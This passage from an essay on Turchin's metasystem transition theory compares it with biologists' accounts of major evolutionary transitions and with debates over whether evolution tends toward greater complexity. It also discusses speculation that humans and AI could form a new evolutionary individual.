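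The two accounts overlap on the regulation of cell division. A body exerts control, even in Joslyn's strict sense, when it keeps its cell numbers steady against disturbance, but not when it merely holds its cells together. Turchin and Joslyn could have used this regulation as their example of control in many-celled organisms, and it would also have supplied the missing defence against cheats.

### Where the lists differ

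| Step | Turchin (1977) | Maynard Smith and Szathmáry (1995) | Szathmáry (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First self-copying systems | Chemical foundations | Molecules in compartments | Protocells |
| Chromosomes | Not listed | Yes | Part of the origin of protocells |
| Genetic code and proteins | Not listed | Yes | Yes, with bacterial cells |
| Eukaryotic cells | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | Not listed | Yes | Part of the origin of eukaryotic cells |
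| Plastids, which carry out photosynthesis in plants | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| Movement | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Many-celled organisms | A transition, but outside the seven stages | Yes | Yes |
| Simple reflex, complex reflex, associating, thinking | Yes, four stages | Not listed | Not listed |
| Animal colonies | A metasystem, but a "blind alley" | Yes | Yes |
| Human society with language | Culture | Yes | Yes |

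Turchin's four stages from simple reflex to thinking are missing from the biologists' lists because they happen inside one organism. When an animal becomes able to learn, no entity loses the ability to reproduce independently. Principia Cybernetica's *The History of Evolution* (1994) later put biological, cognitive and social transitions on separate tracks that influence one another. Separate tracks are tidier than a single series, but they lose some of the unity that made Turchin's theory attractive.

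The eukaryotic cell poses a different problem because it arose when two unlike microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium, joined, so there were no copies of one original system to bring under control. Turchin's followers Joslyn and Heylighen nevertheless counted it as a metasystem transition in *Biological Evolution* (1992), along with the origins of life, multicellular organisms and sex. In a 1995 revision, they referred readers to Maynard Smith and Szathmáry for the details.

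The biologist Alexei Sharov addressed the difficulty in an entry for Principia Cybernetica. He called copying followed by control the homogeneous type of metasystem transition, and added a heterogeneous type in which dissimilar parts join by symbiosis. He wrote that both depend on stable cooperation. His division nearly matches Queller's. It resolves the difficulty but changes the original definition, since copying is no longer essential. The other half of the definition fits better, because the nucleus came to control the mitochondria, and many cells now contain hundreds of them.

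### Ants and people

Turchin accepted that an anthill could be called a single organism, since its ants are too specialized to live outside it, and that it is a metasystem in relation to the individual ant. But he thought that ants cooperate only in their lowest functions, such as feeding and reproduction. There is no "contact among brains", so the colony builds no new models of the world, and he considered it frozen in its development.

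The biologists count an ant colony as a major transition because of how it reproduces. Workers pass on their genes mainly through the queen's offspring, and a successful colony produces new colonies that resemble it. Some researchers propose a stricter rule that counts only insect societies whose workers are always sterile, according to *Social evolution and the what, when, why and how* (Nonacs, Denton and colleagues, 2022), a survey of recent work.

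Human societies, by contrast, pass Turchin's test easily, because language lets people work on shared models of the world. They fit the biological criteria less well, since most people can have children and a society does not produce daughter societies as a beehive does. Szathmáry grants that human groups are too short-lived for a major transition in the purely biological sense. He keeps them on his list because language is a new system of inheritance and lets unrelated people negotiate a division of labour. He also argues that groups with more successful customs can spread and displace others. He compares grandmothers to a caste that no longer breeds, but the comparison is weak because grandmothers have already had children.

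Turchin's "blind alley" is also a judgement about what came later. Szathmáry has a similar category, the limited transition, for unions that did not lead to many new species. He puts ant supercolonies in this category but keeps ordinary insect colonies on the main list. His test can at least be applied by counting species, whereas Turchin takes the growth of intelligence as the standard and finds that ants fall short of it.

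### Heylighen's attempt to join the theories

Heylighen compared the two theories in *Evolutionary Transitions*, a review article for the journal *Complexity* in 2000. He praised Maynard Smith and Szathmáry for their detailed biology, but he thought they lacked a unifying concept, offered no general solution to the free-rider problem and did not explain how the control of mitochondria had evolved. Turchin had a unifying concept, but he knew less biology and had not addressed how cooperation can evolve.

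He found a possible link in *Evolution's Arrow* (2000), by the Australian writer John Stewart. Stewart argued that a "manager" can take control of a group for selfish reasons and still make it more cooperative. A farmer who wants more food spaces the plants and removes the weeds, so the plants compete less and reproduce better. Similarly, a chieftain who first dominates a band by force may end up organizing it. On this account, the control in Turchin's theory serves to stop free riders. Stewart's *Towards a general theory of the major cooperative evolutionary transitions* (2020) applied the approach to complex cells, many-celled organisms and human societies.

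The idea works only when the manager gains more from a productive group than from exploiting it and moving on. It also requires a real manager. Heylighen counted moral beliefs and genes for altruism as internal managers, but if any shared rule can be a manager, the term is as loose as "control" was in some of Turchin's examples.

There is little sign that the biologists drew on Turchin. Heylighen wrote that the writers he reviewed had worked mostly in isolation, and that Turchin's book had been largely ignored. Szathmáry credited biologists such as John Tyler Bonner and Leo Buss with opening up the field, but not Turchin. Influence ran mainly from the biologists to the metasystem theorists. Last (2015), in *Human Metasystem Transition (HMST) Theory*, treats "metasystem" and "major transition" as names for the same thing. He finds three such transitions in human history: to tribes through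 hunting and language, to kingdoms through farming and writing, and to nation-states through industry and printing. None of them produced societies that reproduce as wholes, so they would not meet the biologists' stricter criterion.

### A shorter list

Szathmáry's 2015 revision reduced the eight transitions to seven. He made chromosomes part of the origin of cells and sex part of the origin of eukaryotic cells. A mating pair does not give rise to further mating pairs or become part of anything larger, though sex had looked like a transition because two individuals must cooperate to reproduce. He added the origin of plastids because they arose when a eukaryotic cell took in a photosynthetic bacterium, much later than the union that produced mitochondria.

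He kept both of the original criteria, new wholes and new kinds of inheritance, because he thinks they depend on each other. For example, cells could not specialize until they could pass on their specialization. The philosopher Okasha, in *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, an article with the same title as the 1995 book, would keep only the first. Okasha finds it unclear what counts as a change in how organisms transmit information. He also thinks a general theory needs events that are alike, and most evolutionary events do not form new wholes out of units that once lived freely. His definition excludes the genetic code, the change from RNA to DNA, sex and human language.

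Okasha's criterion is clearer, and it leaves very little overlap with Turchin. It excludes culture, the only late stage the two lists had shared. The remaining transitions are the union of cells, which Turchin left out of his seven stages, and insect colonies, which he dismissed. The drawback is that the theory no longer covers language, although language changed what people can inherit from one another more than anything else in human history.

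Okasha also doubts how much a general theory could explain. Kinship and the control of cheats may matter in every transition, but they do not explain how the first cell membrane formed. He also warns against assuming that every case involves cheats. Some researchers have called any useful substance that bacteria release a "public good" without checking whether making it lowers the bacteria's fitness.

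### Humans and AI as a new individual

Robin, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Major Evolutionary Transitions and the Roles of Facilitation and Information*, suggested that information created by computer algorithms might help bring about a future transition that merges living and non-living things. Rainey made a more specific proposal in 2023. He thought it extremely unlikely that human groups would ever become units like beehives, but much easier for a person and an AI device to become such a unit together. The device would not have to enter human genes, because a law could require every child to receive a device with a copy of what the parents' devices had learned. Natural selection could then act on the pair, since families would differ in their combinations of person and AI, children would inherit these combinations, and some combinations would leave more children than others.

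The inheritance is the weak point. A human generation takes decades, and AI software changes within months, so most of what a child inherited would soon be obsolete. Companies also send the same updates to millions of users, which removes the differences that selection between groups depends on, much as migration between groups does in Szathmáry's model. Rainey's law would have to preserve old software as well as copy it.

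In a 2025 article in *PNAS*, Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg imagined another possibility, an AI system that spreads throughout society, advises people, learns from them and modifies its own code, but does not reproduce (quoted at length in Bownds, 2025, *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*). Rainey explained in 2026 that such a system could change how selection acts on people without forming a new individual with them, because the combination would have no offspring. A new individual could form only if AI systems reproduced and became partners of humans, or if parents passed AI on to their children.

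His 2026 article also considers businesses, which could store their routines and knowledge in an AI system, copy the system to a new site and recruit new people there. The new site would be something like offspring, and the slow pace of human generations would not limit how fast firms reproduce. But firms also imitate one another and buy the same software, so the offspring might resemble competitors as much as the parent firm.

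If a true union did form, Rainey sees no reason why humans should control it. In the eukaryotic cell, one partner gave rise to the nucleus and the other became the mitochondrion, which is essential but subordinate. Humans could also become the subordinate partner, even though they had created the other one. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* stresses that Rainey is only asking how people could recognize such a transition, not predicting one.

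In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (2026), Shi replies to Rainey and Hochberg that a unit of selection need not be a single mind. Shi describes five levels of integration between a human and an AI, from using a tool to sharing a system for representing events. At the highest level, the person's recollections would change the AI's record, that record would change what the person later remembered, and both could use the result in many kinds of task. Shi considers AI help with organizing information common today, but finds no evidence that any human and AI have reached the highest level.

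The same distinction separates Turchin's forecast from Rainey's. People with directly connected nervous systems might share memories and form one mind in Shi's sense. But the immortal super-beings that Turchin and Joslyn predicted in 1989 would not need descendants, and without descendants they would not be evolutionary individuals in Rainey's sense, however intelligent they became.

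## The dispute over whether evolution has a direction

Turchin's forecasts assume that evolution will keep adding levels of control. This assumption rests on three claims, each of which needs its own support: the historical claim that life has become more complex, the causal claim that natural selection tends to make it more complex, and the moral claim that people ought to further the increase. Most biologists in this dispute accept that the maximum complexity of organisms has increased over time, and argue about the rest.

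### Turchin's law and Turchin's plan

In the first chapter of *The Phenomenon of Science*, Turchin writes that, as far as we know, living matter has always grown in mass and complexity. He then tries to show that each stage in the evolution of the nervous system "follows inevitably from the basic law of evolution". By this he means Darwin's mechanism, in which organisms make many slightly different copies of themselves and the more viable ones replace the others. Complexity is not part of this law, so Turchin still has to show that selection leads to it. His argument about nerve nets is meant to do this.

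In the last chapter, the basic law of evolution takes on another meaning and becomes a "majestic general plan", which appears in the growing complexity of matter. Complexity is now part of the law instead of something to explain, and the strong evidence for natural selection does not support such a law.

The last chapter also contains a more cautious theory. Turchin says that the laws of nature give only probabilities, and he stresses that small causes can have large effects, citing the old rhyme in which a missing horseshoe nail leads to the defeat of an army. He even wonders whether life on Earth has followed a false course from the beginning. Some of this fits with the first chapter, because perhaps some lineage was bound to take each step even though any particular lineage, such as the ants, could get stuck. But if all life on Earth could be on a false course, further steps are not inevitable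 even in this weaker sense.

Loren Graham, in his foreword to Turchin's book, understood him to mean that there are "no goals in evolution", only patterns that result from trial and error. In his 1986 review, Joslyn was troubled by sentences such as "Nature's next task is to control movement". He hoped they came from translation and from writing for general readers, not from a belief in a purposeful force. Both were probably right that Turchin did not believe in a planner. But evolution could have a direction without a planner, and biologists dispute whether it does.

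### How complexity can rise without a push

Szathmáry and Maynard Smith argued in their 1995 article in *Nature* that there is no theoretical reason to expect lineages to become more complex with time, and no evidence that they generally do. In their book, they added that bacteria are probably no more complex today than two billion years ago. They accepted, however, that animals are more complex than single cells.

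In *Full House* (1996), the American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known case that evolution has no inherent drive toward complexity. Life began near the lowest complexity that a living thing can have, which he called the left wall, so random change could spread only toward greater complexity.

In a small model of how this works, eight lineages start at level 1. At each step, half of the lineages at each level move up and the other half move down, except at level 1, where the other half stay where they are.

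| Step | At level 1 | At level 2 | At level 3 | At level 4 | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.75 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Mean complexity doubles and maximum complexity quadruples, although only the lower limit on complexity favours an increase. Most lineages stay near that limit, as bacteria have in the real history of life.

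Gould's wider point was that extremes are a poor guide to what is happening to a whole population, and he used baseball as an example. Seven major-league players hit safely in more than 40 per cent of their official turns at bat between 1900 and 1930, but no player has done so since 1941. He argued that the best averages fell because play had improved and the differences between players had shrunk.

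Gould's position on complexity changed. Beliefnet's *the accidental creationist* (2002), by a critic of Gould, points out that in 1989 he would not concede that complexity had tended to grow. By 1996 he conceded that maximum complexity, and perhaps the average, had risen, but he called the rise random. Miconi (2008), in *Evolution and Complexity*, found that other writers still misread Gould and Maynard Smith as denying any rise in the maximum.

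The model proves that a floor is enough to produce a rise, but not that the floor caused the rise that happened, because a population with a real upward bias can show much the same overall pattern.

### Tests for passive and driven trends

The American biologist Daniel McShea worked out ways to distinguish passive trends in complexity from driven ones. In a passive trend, average or maximum complexity rises only because lineages spread away from a lower limit. In a driven trend, increases outnumber decreases within lineages. *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution* (McShea 1996) describes two tests, which he tried on simulated lineages that could become more or less complex, split or die out.

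One test is to follow the simplest members of a group. If they become more complex as the group diversifies, something is probably driving the trend. If they stay the same, the trend could be of either kind.

The other test compares ancestors with their descendants. It works only for lineages well above the floor, as the model above shows. Over the model's three steps, there are 12 moves up and 4 moves down. This difference isn't evidence of a bias, because 8 of the upward moves start from level 1, where no downward move is possible. Among lineages at level 2 or higher, there are 4 moves each way.

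McShea applied the tests to backbones, which are convenient because each is a row of comparable parts. He measured how much the vertebrae of one animal differ from each other, after correcting for body size. If four vertebrae were 10, 10, 13 and 15 millimetres long, the mean would be 12 and the average distance from it would be (2 + 2 + 1 + 3) / 4 = 2 millimetres. Vertebrae vary little along the backbone in most fish and much more in mammals, so the average and the maximum for vertebrates have risen. Yet the minimum stayed at about the level of fish, and the comparison of ancestors with descendants showed no bias, so this trend looks passive.

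Other groups gave different results. Among free-living aquatic arthropods (crabs, trilobites and their relatives), the number of leg types rose for roughly the first half of the past 540 million years and then levelled off. The minimum also rose for a while, which suggests a driven trend. Sponges became more colonial and corals less so. McShea called his own conclusion an "emphatic agnosticism" because researchers had studied few groups. In most cases they could have predicted a trend before measuring it, which he thought might have influenced their choice of groups, perhaps unconsciously.

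Later work has not settled the matter. The 2020 paper *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria* reports a driven trend in one group of bacteria, although Gould had used bacteria as his example of life that stays simple. It also uses a third test, which takes a branch far above the minimum complexity and checks whether its members are skewed toward high values, as the whole group is. *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity* (2019) warns that a few sudden shifts, such as those caused by ecological change, can look like a steady trend when the data are coarse.

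For Turchin, nested levels matter more than legs or vertebrae. The great steps, such as the origin of many-celled organisms, are too few for statistics, so Marcot and McShea (2007), in *Increasing hierarchical complexity throughout the history of life*, studied smaller changes of the same type, in which the parts of a colony or body became more or less unified. They used published family trees from across the tree of life to work out where such changes had occurred, then tested whether increases and decreases happened at equal rates. In most groups they could not reject equal rates, and in several the bias was toward decrease.

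This is the most direct evidence against a driven rise in levels, but it is weaker than it seems. If a group shows six increases and two decreases, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 29 per cent of the time even if both were equally likely. A standard test on so few changes would therefore not detect even a threefold bias, although the decreases themselves are harder to dismiss.

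### Lineages that became simpler

Simplification has gone far in some lineages. Myxozoans, tiny parasites of fish and worms, belong to the same branch of animals as jellyfish and hydras, but they have no nervous system or gut. In Turchin's terms, they lost the simple reflex that their ancestors had. Baker's yeast lives mostly as single cells, though it descends from fungi that grew as many-celled threads. Some bees whose ancestors lived in colonies have gone back to living alone.

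Heylighen (1996), in *The Growth of Structural and Functional Complexity during Evolution*, gave the fullest reply on Turchin's side. He accepted that whales, seals and otters have simpler backbones than their ancestors on land, since water supports the body evenly, but he considered this a small change. He argued that a parasite can be simple only because its host is complex enough to keep its own internal conditions steady. The host then evolves defences, the parasite evolves ways around them, and the two together become more complex.

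The point about hosts is valid, but it concerns whole ecosystems rather than lineages. If an ecosystem becomes more complex while half of its lineages become simpler, lineages have no general tendency to become more complex. The point also doesn't apply to yeast, which has no host.

### Counting levels of control

In their entry for Principia Cybernetica, Turchin and Joslyn wrote that metasystem transitions provide "a kind of objective quantitative measure of evolution", by which adding levels of control is progress and losing them is regress.

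The measure is hard to apply outside the animal kingdom. A bacterium that swims toward food has movement and a link from stimulus to response, so by Turchin's formulas it has reached his third stage. An oak tree does not move from place to place, so it has arguably reached only the first. Counting the slow turning of leaves toward light, which Turchin mentions, as controlled movement would raise the oak's score, but the score would then depend on the judgment of whoever assigns it. Medawar had made a similar complaint about Teilhard's treatment of plants.

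McShea suspected that many such rankings start from humans and work backward. He criticized a list of eight levels that the American botanist G. Ledyard Stebbins published in 1969. Its early levels are nested, with molecules inside cells. The later levels add limbs, nervous systems, warm blood and finally human beings, but none of these contains the level before it. McShea doubted that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list followed any consistent standard either, apart from closeness to humans.

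Turchin's series is better than Stebbins's in one respect, because it applies the same formula at every step. An octopus could advance through it as well as an ape. However, Turchin had to choose what to count, and his choice, control of behaviour, favours animals like us. Counting nested levels, as McShea's *The hierarchical structure of organisms* (2001) does, gives a different order. It ranks a highly unified colony of bryozoans, small filter-feeding sea animals, above a solitary octopus, which Turchin's series would place far above the colony.

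Even a neutral measure of complexity can favour humans in practice. Biologists have counted cell types, but they have studied the tissues of humans and other vertebrates much more closely than those of worms, so they have probably distinguished more types in them. One measure also cannot replace the others. *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals* (2023) notes that complexity at one level of an organism often poorly predicts complexity at another. The 2025 article *Evolution, Complexity, and Life History Theory* recommends concentrating on purposeful complexity and measuring it by studying how organisms divide their resources between growth, survival and offspring. This approach would be closer to what Turchin meant by control, and it would not rely on a list that ends in human culture.

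### Arguments for an upward tendency

Principia Cybernetica's entry *The Growth of Complexity* concedes that very simple systems can be as fit as very complex ones. To explain why selection should still favour complexity, Heylighen drew on a law that the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby stated in the 1950s. To keep itself stable, a system needs at least as many different responses as there are disturbances to counter. For instance, an animal that can digest more kinds of food can survive in more places.

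Having more possible responses also makes it harder to choose among them. With 100 possible actions, there are 100^10, or 10^20, sequences of ten. An animal can choose among so many only by grouping actions under goals, so that "hunt" directs "stalk" and "run", which direct the legs. Heylighen concluded that growing variety leads to new levels of control. Since each species is part of the environment of others, an increase in one species' variety creates a need for more variety in the others.

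Heylighen compared evolution to a rock rolling down a mountain. Nobody can predict which valley it will end up in, but it will end up lower than it began. In this comparison, moving lower corresponds to being able to survive a wider range of conditions. A woolly mammoth is fitter than a hairless elephant only while the climate is cold, but he considered it fitter in an absolute sense than a cold-blooded reptile, because a mammoth can regulate its own temperature.

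Mammoths are a poor example, because they died out while reptiles survived. A wider range of responses is an advantage if everything else is equal, but it seldom is. A warm-blooded animal needs around ten times as much food as a reptile of the same weight. Heylighen acknowledged such drawbacks and accepted that snails and mosses may have no reason to change. His remaining claim is that some lineages will be drawn into races that make them more complex. This is plausible, and a purely random walk leaves it out, but it is far from a law for all life.

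His measure also undermines Turchin's. A system that survives conditions A, B and C ranks neither above nor below one that survives C, D and E, though both rank below a system that survives all five. Systems therefore cannot all be ranked on a single scale, such as a number of levels.

Although McShea was sceptical, he and the philosopher Robert Brandon later proposed a tendency of their own, which they called the zero-force evolutionary law. As *Towards a Research Programme Aiming at Causes and Consequences of Reticulate Evolution* summarizes it, diversity and complexity increase on average in any evolutionary system when there is no selection, other force or constraint. This happens because parts that change at random have more ways to differ than to match. If two identical parts each grow or shrink at random by one unit in every generation, the average difference between their lengths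 is 1 after one generation and 1.5 after two.

This would be a driven tendency, and selection would hold it back. But complexity here means only that the parts differ. McShea had already accepted in 1996 that a wrecked car is complex in this sense. His law would predict a growing variety of parts whether or not they did anything useful, but it cannot explain why any of them should come under control.

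Two other proposals build usefulness into the definition. *Evolution of Biological Complexity* (2000) measures the information that a genome holds about its environment. Selection keeps mutations that add such information and removes mutations that lose it, so the amount should rise. The argument works best in a stable environment, because a change in the environment can make the stored information useless.

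Wong and colleagues proposed a broader law in 2023, meant to cover minerals and stars as well as organisms. It uses functional information, which is

I = −log₂ F,

where F is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform some function at least as well as the one in question. If one RNA molecule in 1,024 can bind a target, binding it takes 10 bits. If only one in about a million can bind it tightly, tight binding takes 20. Their law, which *Biological arrow of time* (2024) quotes in full, predicts that a system's functional information will increase if many of its configurations undergo selection for one or more functions.

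Under this law, functional information increases if a system undergoes selection for a function. This is close to true by definition, because effective selection for a function improves performance, and fewer configurations can match the improved performance. The result also depends on which function someone chooses to measure. A myxozoan, for example, may have gained functional information for infecting fish while losing all of it for nervous control. Nobody can count the possible configurations of a whole animal, so the law is hard to test on animals, where Turchin would most need it.

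### Were the steps likely?

Even if selection favours a step, the step may be extremely rare. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that human beings appeared surprisingly late in the time available to life on Earth. He inferred that intelligence depends on a few "hard steps", each of which would normally take much longer than a planet has. With *n* such steps, the chance that all have happened by time *t* is roughly proportional to t^n. On the rare planets where they all happen within a habitable period *T*, the last one therefore comes on average at

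n / (n + 1) × T.

If the Earth is habitable for about 5.5 billion years and there are four hard steps, intelligence should appear after 4.4 billion years, which is close to when it did. On this view Turchin's "inevitably" is wrong, because life on almost every other planet would never become intelligent.

Mills and colleagues challenged Carter's model in 2025. They suggested that the steps could not happen until the Earth's surface had the right conditions, such as enough oxygen for large animals, but then happened fairly soon. A step that seems to have happened only once, such as the origin of eukaryotic cells, may have happened several times, with the other lineages dying out and leaving no trace, though this would be difficult to confirm. If they are right, the history of life is more predictable than Carter thought. This supports Turchin only in part, because the planet's slow chemistry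 would determine how fast evolution proceeds.

### Should people follow the plan?

Even if evolution had a direction, Turchin's moral claim would not follow from it, as he knew. He wrote that people can use science to work out how to reach a goal but not to choose one, just as a traveller cannot decide where to go by studying train timetables. He thought that choosing a supreme goal requires an act of will. Joslyn argued similarly in his review that science can rule out goals that conflict with the facts but cannot supply any.

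Turchin then tried to show that choosing to contribute to evolution is almost unavoidable. He wrote that ethical teachings that oppose the plan of evolution, or are merely alien to it, "will be erased from the memory of the world". He argued that people dread death and want something of themselves to last, and that they can achieve this only by making a constructive contribution to evolution, which he called the Highest Good. He admitted that logic could not persuade someone who did not care about lasting.

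Turchin's argument is consistent as advice to people who want to leave a permanent mark, but his own examples cast doubt on his prediction about what lasts. He regarded ant societies as a blind alley, yet they have existed for about 100 million years. Bacteria have lasted far longer without adding any of his later levels. Destruction can be permanent too, since whoever kills the last member of a species changes all later evolution. Nobody can say in advance which teachings will disappear for opposing the plan of evolution, and a believer in the plan can always conclude that a teaching that disappeared must have opposed it.

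Turchin also wanted people to discard traditional values that conflict with the Highest Good "as ruthlessly as we suppress animal instincts". Some earlier believers in evolutionary progress had drawn dangerous conclusions from it. *Better than bacteria*, The Independent's review of the British edition of Gould's book, recalls that some writers after Darwin ranked human races as more or less evolved and claimed that the supposedly superior ones had a right to rule. Turchin hated tyranny and did not intend anything like this. He believed that the plan requires individual freedom, because evolution now depends on creative individuals.

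But evolution may instead tend toward less freedom. McShea (2016), in *Three Trends in the History of Life*, links one long-term trend to a loss of autonomy among the lower-level units, which become more like parts of a machine. If that is the direction of evolution, anyone who values freedom as Turchin did has a reason to resist it.
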